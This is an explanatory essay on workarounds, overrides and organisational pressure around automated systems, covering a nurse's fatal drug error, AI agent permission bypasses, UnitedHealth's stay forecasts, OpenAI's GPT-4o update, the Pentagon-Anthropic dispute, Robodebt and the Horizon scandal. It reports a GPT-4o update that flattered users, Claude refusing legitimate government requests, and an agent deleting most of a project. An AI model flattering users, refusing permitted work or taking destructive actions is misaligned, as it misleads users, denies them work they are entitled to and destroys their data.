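The jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide and convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. Recklessness requires consciously disregarding a serious risk, whereas criminal negligence can be a gross failure to notice one. The verdict is therefore compatible with the claim that overriding had come to seem normal to her. The judge gave her three years' probation, with the conviction to be expunged if she completed it (KFF Health News, *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*). She completed the probation in May 2025, according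 to *RaDonda Vaught homicide case* (Churcher, 2022), an encyclopedia entry with later updates. Two months earlier, an appeals court had refused to restore her nursing licence (Becker's Hospital Review, *Tennessee court denies RaDonda Vaught’s bid to reinstate nursing license*).

### The hospital's share

A state investigator, Ramona Smith, testified that Vanderbilt carried "a heavy burden of responsibility" for the death. She was reading from her summary of a 2019 meeting, and the judgement was the Tennessee health department's. The department did not discipline the hospital, because a department lawyer had advised that discipline required gross negligence. Smith's own investigation covered only Vaught's error.

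Vanderbilt did not report the error to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to, and told the medical examiner's office that Murphey had died of natural causes. It fired Vaught and reached a settlement that barred the family from speaking publicly about the death. Federal inspectors visited in October 2018 after an anonymous tip. They found that the hospital's policy listed vecuronium as a high-risk drug but gave no guidance on monitoring patients who received it. They also found that the hospital had not thoroughly analysed the causes of the error, and concluded that its failures put all patients in immediate jeopardy.

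The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit that collects reports of drug errors, objected strongly to the conviction. *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022) lists failures that ISMP thinks the jury heard too little about. The cabinet displayed a paralysing drug after the user typed only two letters, and it couldn't search brand and generic names together. Vanderbilt didn't keep the drug in a sealed emergency kit, and its radiology unit had no barcode scanner to check the vial against the order. ISMP had published advice on paralysing drugs in 2016, and had received reports of the same "VE" mix-up before Murphey's death.

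ISMP separates human error, such as picking up the wrong vial, from at-risk behaviour, in which people take a risk because they don't see the danger or believe it is justified. It reserves "reckless" for people who see a serious risk and ignore it. ISMP argues that, by this standard, the hospital should have consoled Vaught over the mix-up and coached her on her risky choices. She had an explanation even for the powder, which she thought was a substitute bought during a drug shortage.

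This argument is more convincing about the override than about the label. Nurses had used overrides for Murphey almost two dozen times without apparent harm, so Vaught had little reason to see another as dangerous. ISMP replies that other trained staff have missed or misunderstood the warning on the cap. That is a good reason for a hospital not to depend on the warning, but it doesn't make missing it blameless, especially when the drug also looked wrong.

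Soon after the verdict, ISMP and the American Nurses Association also warned that prosecuting nurses would discourage them from reporting mistakes. Neither had measured this effect, but the prosecutors' use of Vaught's admissions gave nurses an obvious reason to say less. Hospitals need honest reports to find out which workarounds their staff rely on.

### Making the cabinets safer

On 1 March 2018, Vanderbilt removed vecuronium from the list of drugs that nurses could obtain by override. It kept rocuronium, a similar drug, on the list because it judged that delays in an emergency would be more dangerous. After the federal inspection, it also required nurses to type "PARA" to find any paralysing drug by override, so a search for Versed could no longer bring one up.

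The cabinet makers moved more slowly. KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* reports that by spring 2022, Omnicell had added a five-letter minimum for searches, in 2020, but left it off by default. BD had raised its default to three letters in 2019 and planned to raise it to five, which it did later in 2022, according to Churcher. ISMP's research suggests that requiring five letters would prevent almost all mix-ups of this kind. Since Vaught's arrest in 2019, ISMP had received at least seven reports of staff who typed three letters or fewer and gave, or nearly gave, the wrong drug. One report involved the same two drugs as Vaught's case.

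The new safeguard was meant to make one workaround safer, but it also slowed people down and led at least one nurse to use another. Michelle Lehner, who works near Atlanta, spent almost 20 minutes looking for an anti-inflammatory drug called Solu-Medrol because she had left out the hyphen. She gave up on the cabinet and took the drug from an old cart that the hospital kept for power cuts. She would rather hospitals isolated the most dangerous drugs than made every search harder.

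Hospitals can also reduce the need for overrides. ECRI's *Call to Action* recommends that a pharmacist verify orders beforehand whenever possible, so that nurses can take drugs from the patient's own list without a five-letter search. It also suggests pinning emergency drugs to the top of the screen, which would speed up the cases for which hospitals created the override.

### Standing permissions for AI agents

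People who use AI agents can avoid delays in similar ways. They can give an agent standing permission for certain actions or turn off permission requests altogether. Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed these requests or chosen not to be asked again about commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began without requests.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counted 5% that allowed any command and another 43% that were nearly as broad in practice. These may be shares of all users or only of those with a standing permission, so either about half or about a quarter of users had let the agent run almost any command.

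Some of this is sensible, because fewer harmless requests leave people more attention for the rest. The 62% also includes people who did this only once. Sessions with no requests are more worrying, although some may have run on isolated machines that held nothing valuable. The figures date from before auto mode became the default.

The growth fits Rasmussen's account, since every request takes time and skipping one usually does no harm. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted auto mode because tiredness with the requests was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. But standing permissions also accumulate the longer people use a product, so the rising share doesn't prove that individual users were becoming less careful.

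Inadequate user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 80 of those cases, the user had turned off approval requests, which the study attributes to the effort of answering hundreds of them in a session. Users also turn off safeguards that block legitimate work. Some agents run in a restricted environment that can stop a programmer from testing or building a project, and repeated offers to lift the restriction push users to disable it permanently. One user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

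Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack and 83 describe a weakness with no proven damage. Among incidents and attacks where it was known whether people recovered, 40% involved some permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. These figures cover every cause, including many cases in which nobody had turned off a safeguard. People are also more likely to post about a dramatic loss than an uneventful session, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often sessions without approval requests go wrong.

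The 80 cases also don't show that approval requests would have saved the files. If users had refused 13.6% of requests, as Anthropic's testers did, they would have stopped the agent in about 11 of those cases, though people might check more carefully when the files are their own. The study attributed more reports at least partly to the model (168) or to the software that runs its commands and is meant to restrain it (218), and many reports had more than one cause. Giving an agent access to irreplaceable files without a backup may often have mattered more than turning off the requests.

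### Who answers for a shortcut

A person who uses a workaround is partly excused if everyone else uses it too. Common use explains why the risk didn't come to mind, and someone new may never have seen the work done any other way. The excuse is much weaker when the case looks different from the usual ones. A clerk who presses "urgent" for a new supplier, as colleagues do every day, has done little wrong by the firm's standards. But if the company name on the supplier's invoice differs from the name on its bank account, the clerk should stop, whatever colleagues usually do. Vaught's override was like the routine use of "urgent", and the powder and the label were warning signs like the mismatched names.

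An organisation is to blame for a workaround if the official route can't get the work done in time. Managers who set a workload and provide a check too slow for it leave staff to choose between breaking the rule and failing at the job. Vanderbilt's responsibility for the workaround depends partly on disputed facts, including whether it told nurses to override and whether the delays had ended by late December. It had less excuse for letting nurses get vecuronium the same way they got a bag of fluids, because ISMP's advice was already public and separating the two would not have slowed routine care.

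Organisations also become responsible by letting a workaround continue. A hospital can count overrides across all its staff, while a nurse sees only her own. Twenty overrides for one patient in three days should have led somebody to ask whether they were all urgent. If managers know about a shortcut and say nothing, staff will reasonably assume it is permitted, and it is unfair to call it misconduct only after someone dies. Managers who didn't know are still at fault if the overrides were logged and nobody read the log.

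Individuals bear more of the responsibility when a quick, workable safeguard is available. A programmer who breaks a clear rule by turning off every check on an employer's live system to save a few seconds can't blame the organisation for making it necessary.

If an organisation bans a popular workaround without fixing the delay behind it, people will probably find another, as Lehner's search for a hyphen suggests. An organisation that finds a workaround should make the ordinary route faster and block the shortcut for the few actions that could do irreversible harm. About two months after Murphey's death, Vanderbilt blocked the override for vecuronium by changing the list, without needing a new cabinet.

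## Pressure to override, and pressure not to

Even if the "urgent" button were blocked, a partner at the accounting firm could still phone the clerk and demand that a payment go out. If the agent has blocked the payment, the partner is pushing the clerk to override the agent. The same partner might also criticise the clerk for querying invoices that the agent had cleared, which pushes the clerk to follow the agent. Either kind of pressure can cause harm, depending on whether the agent is right.

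| | The clerk follows the system | The clerk overrides the system |
|---|---|---|
| The system is right | A forged invoice stays blocked | The firm pays a forged invoice that the system had blocked |
| The system is wrong | The firm pays a forged invoice that the system had cleared | The clerk stops a forged invoice that the system had cleared |

Whether pressure to follow the system helps depends on how often the system is right when people disagree with it, which can be very different from how often it is right overall. Suppose 950 of its 1,000 recommendations are right. A careful clerk overrides 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 19 of the right ones, leaving 29 errors. If the manager forbids overrides, all 50 errors remain. If she instead pushes the clerk to clear blocked payments quickly, the clerk might override 45 wrong recommendations and 200 right ones, leaving 205 errors.

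A worse clerk might override 20 of the wrong recommendations and 60 of the right ones, leaving 90 errors, and the firm would then do better with the system alone. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found a similar pattern at 15 companies that used a test to screen job applicants. Managers who overrode the test's recommendations more often hired workers who left sooner. So a manager who discourages overrides may be right, but she can't know that without checking some of the cases where the clerk and the system disagreed.

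### How managers apply pressure

A direct order is the easiest pressure to trace because it concerns a particular case. A partner who tells the clerk to release a payment has in effect made the decision. OpenAI's managers allegedly did the same when they overruled investigators who wanted to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account. A general instruction, such as Vanderbilt's reported advice to nurses to use overrides, is harder to trace because it affects many cases that the manager never sees.

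A firm can use a target to limit overrides without giving an order about any particular case. Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the firm allows the clerk to override no more than 1%. The clerk can override only ten, so at least 40 wrong recommendations will go through, even if all ten overrides are correct.

Targets affect people most when their pay or job depends on them, and appraisals often count only one kind of mistake. For example, suppliers complain about late payments, so a manager hears of every genuine invoice that a clerk held up, but she may never hear how much money the clerk saved by stopping a forged one. Deadlines discourage people from checking an agent's work, and can also push them to override a block on something urgent.

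Companies can come under pressure too. A large customer can insist on a contract in which the supplier gives up its right to refuse certain uses of its product, and can threaten to do more than take its business elsewhere.

### UnitedHealth's forecasts

Some patients who are not well enough to go home from hospital go to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or rehabilitation. Many older Americans receive their Medicare benefits through private insurers, which can stop paying for this care once they judge that the patient no longer needs it. The insurer UnitedHealth has used a subsidiary, naviHealth, to review these stays since 2019. NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, forecasts how long a patient will need to stay.

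The health news site STAT reported that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days forecast. Employees had to match the forecasts almost exactly or risk losing their jobs, according to the Online Journalism Awards' summary of STAT's series, *Denied by AI*. The target narrowed from 3% in 2022 to 1% in 2023, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database.

One patient in STAT's reporting had a forecast stay of 16.6 days, and 1% of that is about four hours. The target applied to patients overall, so some could stay longer if others left early. But 100 patients with the same forecast would share only 16.6 spare days, and one patient who needed twice the forecast stay would use them all.

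Even good forecasts would not make this target reasonable for each member of staff. Some patients recover faster or more slowly than similar patients did. These differences largely cancel out across tens of thousands of people, but not across one employee's caseload. If stays typically differ from the forecast by eight days, the total for 100 patients will typically be about 5% off. An employee who has to keep within 1% must therefore bring patients' stays closer to the forecast, whether or not that suits the patients.

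UnitedHealth denies that the software decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool that helps staff and families plan for a patient's discharge. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve further care but cannot deny it. If they are unsure whether a patient qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all of them doctors. The company maintains that only these doctors deny coverage, applying Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the forecast. A spokesperson told Becker’s that the tool is "used as a guide".

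Letting coordinators approve care but not deny it is a sensible protection, since a doctor has to look at every denial. But the company acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient still qualifies. Payment can stop after any of these reviews, so the software could affect the number of denials even if no doctor saw a forecast. A coordinator worried about a target could also refer a borderline case to a doctor instead of approving it.

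At least one doctor saw a forecast. STAT reporters Ross and Herman obtained records in which a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day forecast while asserting that a patient named Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. The director also said that Walter had recovered enough. Her insurer, which was Security Health Plan rather than UnitedHealth, stopped paying two days later. A forecast could therefore become part of a doctor's reasoning, but one case can't establish how often that happened.

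### What the court has to decide

Patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The original *Complaint* (2023) alleged that the company used the 1% target to limit its employees' discretion. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), the plaintiffs went further, alleging that UnitedHealth forces nurses and doctors to follow the software precisely.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty to perform a contract in good faith. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise to its members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

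In an *Order* of 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota settled a dispute over evidence but left open whether nH Predict determines coverage. She did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the software's code or data. She did order it to produce records, going back to November 2017, of how it appraised, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. These records could reveal more about pressure than the code would, because they may show what happened to people who departed from the forecasts. She also ordered the company to produce documents on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth.

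Her order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the nH Predict software in 2019. Because naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time, the increase could have come from stricter reviewers, the software's forecasts or both.

The parties were still gathering evidence in September 2026. Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to amend its formal answer, and the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) still denies almost every allegation. No court had yet ruled on whether the software replaced doctors' judgement.

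Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, responds to posts claiming that the software in the case has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90% of the denials that patients appeal are reversed. Few patients appeal, so this is not the error rate for all denials. If an insurer issues 1,000 denials, ten patients appeal and nine of them win, then nine denials, or 0.9% of the total, are known to be wrong. It remains uncertain how many of the other 990 were wrong.

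Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the denials look worse than they are. But some patients with equally strong cases may be too ill or confused to appeal. A reversal also concerns the decision to stop paying, not the accuracy of the forecast. An insurer could wrongly cut off a patient whose forecast was accurate, or make the right decision about one whose forecast was inaccurate. An insurer that loses nine appeals in ten should have independent doctors examine a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

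### The GPT-4o update

People can also face pressure to go ahead when the measurements look good and only a few colleagues have doubts. OpenAI was in this position in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company decided to release it.

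OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

Before OpenAI launched the update, the automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify flattery, and no test at that stage measured it. OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about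 24 hours.

The trial with users was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges these trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had just trained the model to earn better ones. Success therefore showed that the training had worked, but not that the answers were good for people. The testers' doubts were more independent evidence. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to override those doubts on the strength of the automated tests and the trial.

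The pressure OpenAI describes came from the launch process, and its account mentions no deadline or manager pushing the testers. A bad result on a safety test could block a launch, but there was no similar rule for a tester's unease, so the testers' doubts had to outweigh several favourable results. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If that happened regularly, stopping every time would have been unreasonable.

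The company could have postponed the launch for a few days, asked the testers what exactly felt wrong, and written a test for it. Its decision to launch is easier to defend because it could undo the update, and it did so within days. But it couldn't undo anything users had done in the meantime with the model's encouragement.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the trial looks good and the only evidence of a problem is people's impressions. A tester who feels that something is wrong now has a recognised reason to hold up a launch, though someone still has to decide how strong those impressions must be.

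### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept the bans on these two uses.

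The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

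Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In March, the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws.

A military that depends on a private company's software needs it to work during an operation, and voters cannot remove the company's executives. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting. He also said its leaders had told him in December that the department would have to phone the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If so, Anthropic would have been approving individual military actions. Amodei said the company had never objected to particular operations, and the California court found no evidence that it had sought any control over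 them beyond its terms of use.

Michael's warning covers two separate dangers. The first is that Anthropic might interfere from outside, but the court found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it. The second is that training has already made the model unwilling to do certain tasks, so it could refuse them without any action by Anthropic. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. The department can test each new model for such refusals before using it, though no test will find all of them.

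The two limits in dispute have little to do with either danger. They were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them or to see how the department used Claude. Dropping them would not have made the model less likely to stop in the middle of an operation.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. The department had kept negotiating a contract with the company after designating it a risk, which she found hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She accepted that the department could choose any supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

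A month later, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of the three judges found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. They noted that restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes their concern about the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

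The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand for now. The third judge dissented, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

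Neither ruling settles whether the limits were wise. If Claude is as unreliable in autonomous weapons as Amodei believes, forcing Anthropic to drop its limit on that use could get people killed. If he is wrong, or if a less reliable weapon is still better than none in some emergency, the limit could lead to soldiers' deaths. Anthropic knows more about how its model fails, and the department knows more about how it would use the model and what else could stop an error.

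A customer who rejects a supplier's terms can buy from somebody else, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. Telling contractors to cut all ties with the company went much further. Whatever the motive, it showed other AI developers that they could lose far more than one contract by refusing a use they considered dangerous.

### Pressing and complying

People who give way to pressure often blame the person who applied it, who may reply that nobody had to obey. Each can be right that the other is responsible, but that doesn't excuse either of them. If a manager's target leads a coordinator to end a patient's care, both can be fully responsible for the result by Chockler and Halpern's measure.

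The manager can usually foresee the harm more clearly, because the target affects many cases. Suppose ending care early seriously harms one patient in a hundred. A coordinator who shortens one stay will probably harm nobody, but a manager whose target shortens 1,000 stays should expect it to seriously harm about ten people, even though she can't tell which ones.

Criminal courts in Britain and the United States generally accept duress as an excuse only when the threat was of death or serious injury, so fear of dismissal does not qualify. Morally, that fear is still some excuse, and how much depends on what the person stood to lose and what harm they did to avoid it. An employee who would lose their home along with their job has a good excuse for sending a harmless payment without a second signature, but a much poorer one for cutting off care to a patient who plainly cannot manage at home.

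Pressure can work without threats. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person electric shocks, which were secretly fake. In one version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest level, although they faced no penalty for stopping. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 reached the highest level. Some volunteers may have guessed that the shocks were fake. Still, the results suggest that a person who refuses openly makes it easier for colleagues to refuse, and that a manager who punishes the first refusal will silence others.

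An order does not remove the duty to refuse something clearly wrong. Under the principles that the UN's International Law Commission drew from the Nuremberg trials, people are responsible for crimes they committed under orders if a moral choice was in fact possible for them. Pressure at work rarely involves anything so obvious. A coordinator may not know whether a patient needs three more days, and little work would get done if people had to refuse every doubtful instruction. In doubtful cases the duty is usually to object, record the objection and tell someone with the power to act on it.

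How much blame people deserve for complying depends on whether they had real authority to say no. If coordinators are as free to approve care as UnitedHealth maintains in its defence, a coordinator who fails to approve it for a patient who clearly qualifies is partly to blame. If the plaintiffs are right that staff had to follow the forecasts, their authority was only formal, and most of the blame belongs to whoever set the targets. The medical directors have less excuse than the coordinators, because a doctor who signs a denial is vouching for a medical judgement.

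OpenAI's testers could raise a concern but could not stop the launch. By raising it, they did most of what their position allowed, and the people who went ahead were responsible for the decision. The testers would share the blame only if they had known of a specific danger and kept quiet about it.

Anthropic was free to refuse, and did so despite serious consequences. The company could withstand them, but most employees cannot withstand the consequences of refusing. If Anthropic had given in and Claude had then killed civilians, the Pentagon's demands would not have excused the company, because it had already told officials that the model wasn't reliable enough. If the government had legally compelled Anthropic to comply, the company would have had less choice and would deserve less of the blame.

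Organisations can find out whether their staff are able to say no by checking whether past refusals held and how the people who refused were rated at their next appraisal. They can also require the person applying the pressure to make the decision. If a partner at the accounting firm wants a blocked payment to go out, the system can refuse the clerk's override, accept only the partner's, and log the partner's name and reasons.

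## Rules that cause harm or give false assurance

A written rule is often harder for a clerk to challenge than a partner's order, because whoever wrote the rule has moved on, everyone else is just following it, and the clerk has nobody to argue with. Obeying the rule also feels safe, since few people get into trouble for following the manual.

If a rule is wrong, a machine that applies it perfectly will repeat the mistake in thousands of cases. A rule can also require people to assume that the machine is right, or to carry out a check they have little chance of doing properly.

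### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. The scheme did not need AI, because its central rule was a simple division, which the computers did correctly.

Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight because each fortnight's benefit depended on what they earned in it. The tax office knew only what employers had paid them over a longer period, often a year. The Department of Human Services compared the two records by computer. If they differed and the recipient didn't explain why, the department could average the tax office's figure over the period and treat the result as the person's income in each fortnight. If that average was more than the person could earn before losing benefit, the department assumed that it had overpaid them and raised a debt, according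 to Barnold Law (2023), a legal blog that reprints part of the Royal Commission's report on the scheme.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight (the real rates were different). The first $100 earned each fortnight doesn't affect it, and every dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents until it reaches zero. Three people each earn $26,000 in a year and report every dollar correctly. Each averages $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to $50.

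| How the person earned $26,000 | Correct benefit for the year | Benefit according to the average | Invented debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 every fortnight, on benefit all year | $1,300 | $1,300 | $0 |
| $2,000 every other fortnight, on benefit all year | $6,500 | $1,300 | $5,200 |
| $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then out of work and on benefit | $6,500 | $650 | $5,850 |

The third person claimed benefit for 13 fortnights and earned nothing during them. Averaging assigns half of the person's earlier wages to those fortnights, so an honest claimant appears to have hidden $13,000.

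Averaging therefore works for people with steady wages, but many people on benefits don't have them. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who prepared an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students were especially likely to be affected because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Anyone who loses a job partway through a year and then claims benefits has the same problem.

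The department left recipients to prove that a debt was wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. One casual worker, quoted in a parliamentary report that Barnold Law (2022) reprints, never knew in advance how much work they would get. The benefits agency told the worker to guess their earnings and later sent them a large debt. The worker provided some payslips, "but that didn't change a thing." People who didn't respond could face debt collectors or lose their tax refunds.

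The Robodebt scheme wrongly took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

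### Why nobody stopped the averaging

Robodebt had human reviewers, but many employees processed debt notices without properly reviewing them, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. They did so because their targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS treats this as a case of reviewers whose intentions did not fit the job.

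That explains some of the failure, but better intentions would not have been enough. A careful reviewer who repeated the calculation would have got the same debt. Finding the mistake required fortnightly pay records, which the department had largely stopped collecting from employers itself. Even with those records, a reviewer could have cancelled only the debt under review, and the computers would have kept applying the rule to everyone else.

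The appeals system had the same weakness. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the scheme continued. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions and the department did not appeal against them, so the decisions helped few people beyond those who had complained. Averaging ended only after a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019, when the government conceded that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

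The people responsible for the rule had much better opportunities to find the fault. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way did not fit the law. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Officials could easily have discovered this by averaging the income in a few hundred old cases with complete payslips and counting the false debts.

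Like a manager whose target shortens many patients' stays, whoever approved the rule for hundreds of thousands of people should have expected it to harm some of them. (The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) has since investigated six people whom the Royal Commission referred to it.)

### Full repayment for a small mistake

A rule can identify a real mistake and still do great harm through its penalty. In the Netherlands, parents who received childcare benefit had to pay part of the cost themselves. For years, the tax authority treated this requirement as all or nothing, so parents who couldn't prove they had paid their whole share, or who had made some other small error, could lose the entire year's benefit. A family that had received €12,000 and couldn't account for €200 might have to repay all €12,000.

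Tens of thousands of families were affected, and many went deep into debt. A parliamentary committee titled its 2020 report on the affair *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned in January 2021. The country's highest administrative court had upheld the strict reading of the law for years. In October 2019, it ruled that the authority could reduce the repayment to fit the error, so the harshest part of the rule had been a choice about how to read the law.

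The tax authority also used software to select claims for checking, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that an official reviewed each flagged claim, but the software gave no reason for its score. An official who doesn't know why a family looks suspicious can't tell whether the suspicion is reasonable, and may search the file until some small error turns up. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a small error was enough for the family to lose the whole benefit.

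### Presuming that the computer is right

In England and Wales, a criminal court presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. This presumption contributed to one of Britain's worst miscarriages of justice. In 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run many local branches, began to see shortfalls they couldn't explain. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them. According to Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 based on evidence from Horizon.

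The law was stricter under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which required anyone relying on a computer document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, recommended repeal in 1997. Parliament agreed, and the present presumption has applied since 2000. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working.

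Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes challenging the presumption as a low hurdle in principle. In practice, a sub-postmaster could see only the figures on the branch's own screen, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that contained evidence of faults. To get those records, a defendant had to persuade a court that they mattered, which was difficult without evidence of a fault. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* identifies two further obstacles: the high cost of a challenge and the lack of technical knowledge among lawyers and judges.

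The presumption can also seem more reasonable than it is. Theft is rare so, as with the alerts about violent users, many of the cases a system flags can be false. Suppose Horizon showed a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 sets of branch accounts, and a sub-postmaster stole money in another one of every 10,000. The software would be right 99.99% of the time, but half of the shortfalls it showed would be software errors.

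In December 2019 a High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in large numbers in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash most of the rest.

The presumption that a computer system works doesn't fully explain these convictions. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly and had not disclosed what it knew about Horizon's problems. Many sub-postmasters also pleaded guilty, often to a lesser charge, so no court tested the evidence against them. But the presumption made the Post Office's silence more effective, because a prosecutor who can rely on it doesn't have to look into the system's faults and can wait for the defendant to find them.

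### Attempts to change the presumption

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. It suggested that any reform should cover material that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of fraud-detection software. The reform would exclude breathalyser readings and material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs.

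On 10 March 2026, the House of Lords debated an amendment from Baroness Chakrabarti that would have abolished the presumption. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), courts could still have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after talks with the minister, Baroness Levitt, who preferred to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, gave the minister the benefit of the doubt but objected that her approach left the presumption in place.

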